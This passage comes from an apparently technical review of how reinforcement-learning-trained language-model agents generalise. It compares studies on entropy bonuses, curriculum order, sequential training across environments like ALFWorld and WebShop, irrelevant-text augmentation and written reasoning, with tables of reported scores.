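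Other researchers keep the entropy bonus but restrict it to plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues calculate entropy over only the two most likely tokens, or over the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. Shen's method, AEnt, excludes the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and adjusts the bonus's coefficient whenever entropy moves outside a chosen range. SIREN, the method in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization*, uses only likely tokens at the most uncertain positions and pulls the resulting entropy towards its starting value instead of maximising it.

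These methods stabilise training, but a more stable run does not necessarily produce a better model. In one of Shen's comparisons, entropy and answer length rose sharply midway through training with a fixed coefficient but not with an adjustable one. The two models had similar test scores.

The gains on new mathematics problems are modest. On six tests, a 1.5B model averaged 45.0% with plain GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. All three figures are somewhat too high because each comes from the saved version of the model with the best average test score. On five tests, a 7B model averaged 44.2% without a bonus, 44.5% with an ordinary one and 46.1% with SIREN. Both models had trained on mathematics, so these tests are closer to held-out levels than to new environments.

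### More entropy without better transfer

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of whether entropy helps on unfamiliar tasks, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7B model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other mathematics problems and on two unfamiliar kinds of task, programming and following precise instructions. In the table, pass@64 is the percentage of tasks the model gets right at least once in 64 attempts.

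| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, average | Unfamiliar tasks, average | Unfamiliar tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.40 | 13.15 | 55.30 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 44.99 | 21.10 | 52.47 |
| Higher clipping bound | 0.54 | 43.96 | 18.62 | 49.27 |
| Adjustable entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.35 | 17.98 | 51.07 |
| Learning only from below-average answers | 0.88 | 42.70 | 18.67 | 44.29 |

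The higher clipping bound kept entropy at 0.54, as intended, but the model trained with it did worse on unfamiliar tasks than the model whose entropy had collapsed to 0.02. The adjustable bonus slightly improved mathematics performance but lowered the average score on unfamiliar tasks.

That average combines two opposite effects. With the higher bound, the programming score was 5.88 instead of 12.37, while the instruction-following score was 31.35 instead of 29.83. During training, entropy correlated negatively with programming scores (−0.89) and positively with instruction-following scores (0.63). Randomness may well help with some unfamiliar tasks, but these results give no evidence that it helps in general.

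Training on mathematics raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks, but every trained version solved fewer of those tasks at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) than the original model did. With plain GRPO, the whole decline was in instruction following, which fell from 80.46 to 70.38, while programming improved. The model's answers may have become too similar for 64 attempts to be much better than a few, but this does not seem to be the whole cause. If it were, the versions with more entropy should have lost less, yet the most random one lost the most.

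Jin and colleagues found that training makes a model overconfident. It came to assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and a small entropy bonus reduced this. So there is some evidence that language models become overconfident too, although the usual remedy does not reliably improve their results on unfamiliar tasks.

In the same study, a model trained on only 616 of the mathematics problems did about as well on the tests as one trained on all 17,000. In CoinRun, by contrast, 500 training levels left a large generalisation gap. The most likely reason for the difference is that pretraining had already taught the model most of the mathematics, whereas a CoinRun agent has to learn everything from its training levels.

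### Easy tasks first

Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. They then trained agents on a random mixture, on easy tasks followed by hard ones, or the reverse. The table shows scores on all test tasks from the same environment.

| Model and environment | Mixed | Easy, then hard | Hard, then easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WebShop | 87.9 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
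| 3B, SearchQA | 41.8 | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 73.9 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| 3B, BabyAI | 86.6 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| 7B, WebShop | 86.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| 7B, SearchQA | 46.1 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 80.9 | 83.8 | 81.4 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| 7B, BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.2 | 86.5 |

Starting with easy tasks beat starting with hard ones in nine of the ten cases, by an average of about 2 points. It beat a random mixture by only 0.6 points on average, and the mixture did better in three cases, including the 7B model on WebShop (86.5 against 83.0). These differences are small for test sets of 90 to 400 tasks. The 7B result on ALFWorld is also unreliable, because the mixed agent's published scores on easy tasks (97.7) and hard tasks (97.2) are both higher than its reported average of 92.0.

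The order of training tasks matters less for language-model agents than for the game agents in Frogs, which never won if they started on the hardest levels. Pretraining already gives a language model the basic skill that game agents get from easy levels. The 3B model initially solved 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks, but at that rate about one in six groups of eight attempts contains a success to learn from. After training on hard tasks alone, it solved 42.2% of them.

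Language models fail in the same way as the Frogs agents when pretraining provides no such start. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that an 8B model had almost no success in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning. The researchers had to show it expert demonstrations before the reinforcement learning.

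Mistral selects tasks by difficulty when training its products. It removed problems that its models almost always or never solved, which was the main reason 501,000 well-formed mathematics problems shrank to 38,000. As its larger model, Magistral Medium, improved during training, Mistral added harder problems and dropped solved ones. Rastogi and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed mixture, so this is evidence that a laboratory considers the selection worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much the selection helps.

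### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Scores in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average, but by 9.25 points in the worst case, when SearchQA followed TextCraft.

They also conclude that the model generally learned the second environment at least as well as an agent trained only there, but their full results do not support this. The model scored lower on the second environment than the agent trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs, and by an average of 2.3 points across all 20. The largest loss was on BabyAI, where the model scored 75.59 after first training on ALFWorld, compared with 88.79 after training only on BabyAI. Earlier training can evidently hamper later learning in a language model too, though most of the losses were small.

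Bad habits an agent learns in its first environment can also persist after training in a second. An agent trained only on ALFWorld scored 34.31 on WebShop, but one trained on BabyAI and then ALFWorld scored 13.60, hardly better than after BabyAI alone (10.25). After BabyAI, training on TextCraft raised the WebShop score to only 17.95, while training on SearchQA, which teaches searching, raised it to 33.71. The legacy features of image classifiers persisted in a similar way, but nobody has examined the internals of these agents to see whether the cause is the same.

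Training order also affected scores in other unfamiliar environments. The agent scored 40.63 on TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.00 after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues see this as another benefit of going from easy to hard, since BabyAI gives much more feedback than SearchQA. When they trained the model in all five environments in turn, its final scores were comparable to those from a random mixture, with somewhat more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

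### Irrelevant details and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues report less favourable results for transfer. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. All the agents had first imitated example episodes from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

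| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Scores fell in all 12 tests outside the training environment, by an average of 4.4 points, whereas in the Qwen experiments they rose in most cases. The two studies used different models, environments and preparation, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

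Training on ALFWorld harmed agents' other skills the most, and training on SciWorld harmed them the least. Liu and colleagues attribute this to two properties, as environments with more text in their observations and more steps in their tasks seemed to preserve other skills better. An ALFWorld observation averages 1,572 characters, about half as many as in the other three environments. Realism mattered little, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm than ALFWorld, which simulates a household. With only four environments, though, many other properties could explain the ranking.

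Agents that learned less in training might also have forgotten less. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained more in its own environment than the ALFWorld agent had in ALFWorld. It still did better than the ALFWorld agent on WebShop (36.9 against 30.5), but no better on SciWorld (9.7 against 10.0).

They then tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training episodes. This is the textual equivalent of altering a game's screens. Across two sets of starting weights, the added text raised the score in 11 of 15 tests in other environments, lowered it in three and left one unchanged, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Scores in the training environment hardly changed on average, so better training cannot explain the improvement. This is among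 the best evidence that a remedy for game agents also works for language models, although it mostly prevented losses and did not add new skills. One suggested kind of irrelevant text is a random page from the web shop, but WebShop would then no longer be a wholly unfamiliar test for that agent.

Written reasoning made a larger difference. When the Sokoban agent had to give its moves without reasoning first, its score on Sokoban rose from 49.8 to 74.8, but its scores fell from 20.0 to 9.2 on ALFWorld, from 34.0 to 25.8 on WebShop and from 13.0 to 7.8 on SciWorld. An agent trained on ALFWorld without reasoning solved 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for one trained with reasoning. Liu and colleagues infer that writing out the reasoning makes an agent less likely to rely on shortcuts that work in only one environment.

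The Sokoban result fits the pattern expected from overfitting, with a higher score in training and lower scores elsewhere. But these agents were not allowed to reason during the test, and the study gives no score for the starting model under that condition. Some of the loss may come from being unable to reason in an unfamiliar environment, whatever happened in training. The effect was not uniform, since agents trained on WebShop or SciWorld did slightly better on Sokoban without reasoning.

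### What the model learned before

Comparing the two sets of starting weights also shows how earlier training affects what the model retains. One version had only brief reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other had been trained to imitate episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, a step often called mid-training or supervised fine-tuning.

Imitation helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. After further training on Sokoban, the first version's WebShop score dropped from 34.4 to 15.0, while the second version's dropped from 38.3 to 34.0. The model generated the ALFWorld and WebShop episodes itself, and they included its failures, so the benefit did not depend on expert examples.

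Sokoban was not covered, and the effect was reversed there. Training on WebShop barely changed the first version's Sokoban score (12.5 to 12.8) but lowered the second version's from 14.1 to 9.0. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend as broad a mixture as possible when the agent's eventual tasks are unknown. Two versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly as the Sokoban scores were low to begin with.

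### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. Some of it should apply to larger models, which also have huge vocabularies and write long answers. A uniform entropy bonus therefore carries the same risk for them, although a stronger model may recover better from a stray token.

Results about particular environments are much less likely to carry over, because they differ even between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Xi and colleagues tested 20 pairs of training and test environments, where the two were always different, and in six pairs training helped one model and harmed the other. For example, training on TextCraft lowered the 3B model's average score in the other environments by 0.66 points and raised the 7B model's by 6.65.

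When Mistral trained a 24B model only on mathematics, its score on a programming test rose from 22.7 to 38.3, close to the 42.7 it reached by training on programming. Magistral Medium, another of Mistral's larger models, was trained only on text, but it kept its skill at calling software tools (87.4, compared with 87.2 before) and improved by 5 points on a test of questions about images. These 2025 results suggest that specialised training need not make larger models worse at other tasks. But they are about answering questions, and an agent that has to act over many turns in an unfamiliar environment may be more fragile.

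Language-model agents have no equivalent of the experiment that did most to explain overfitting in games. Cobbe and colleagues could raise the number of CoinRun levels from 100 to 16,000 because a program generated them, but people have to build each new environment for a language model, which is often expensive. The Qwen agents that trained in all five environments were also tested in those five, so their scores do not show how well they would have done in a new one.
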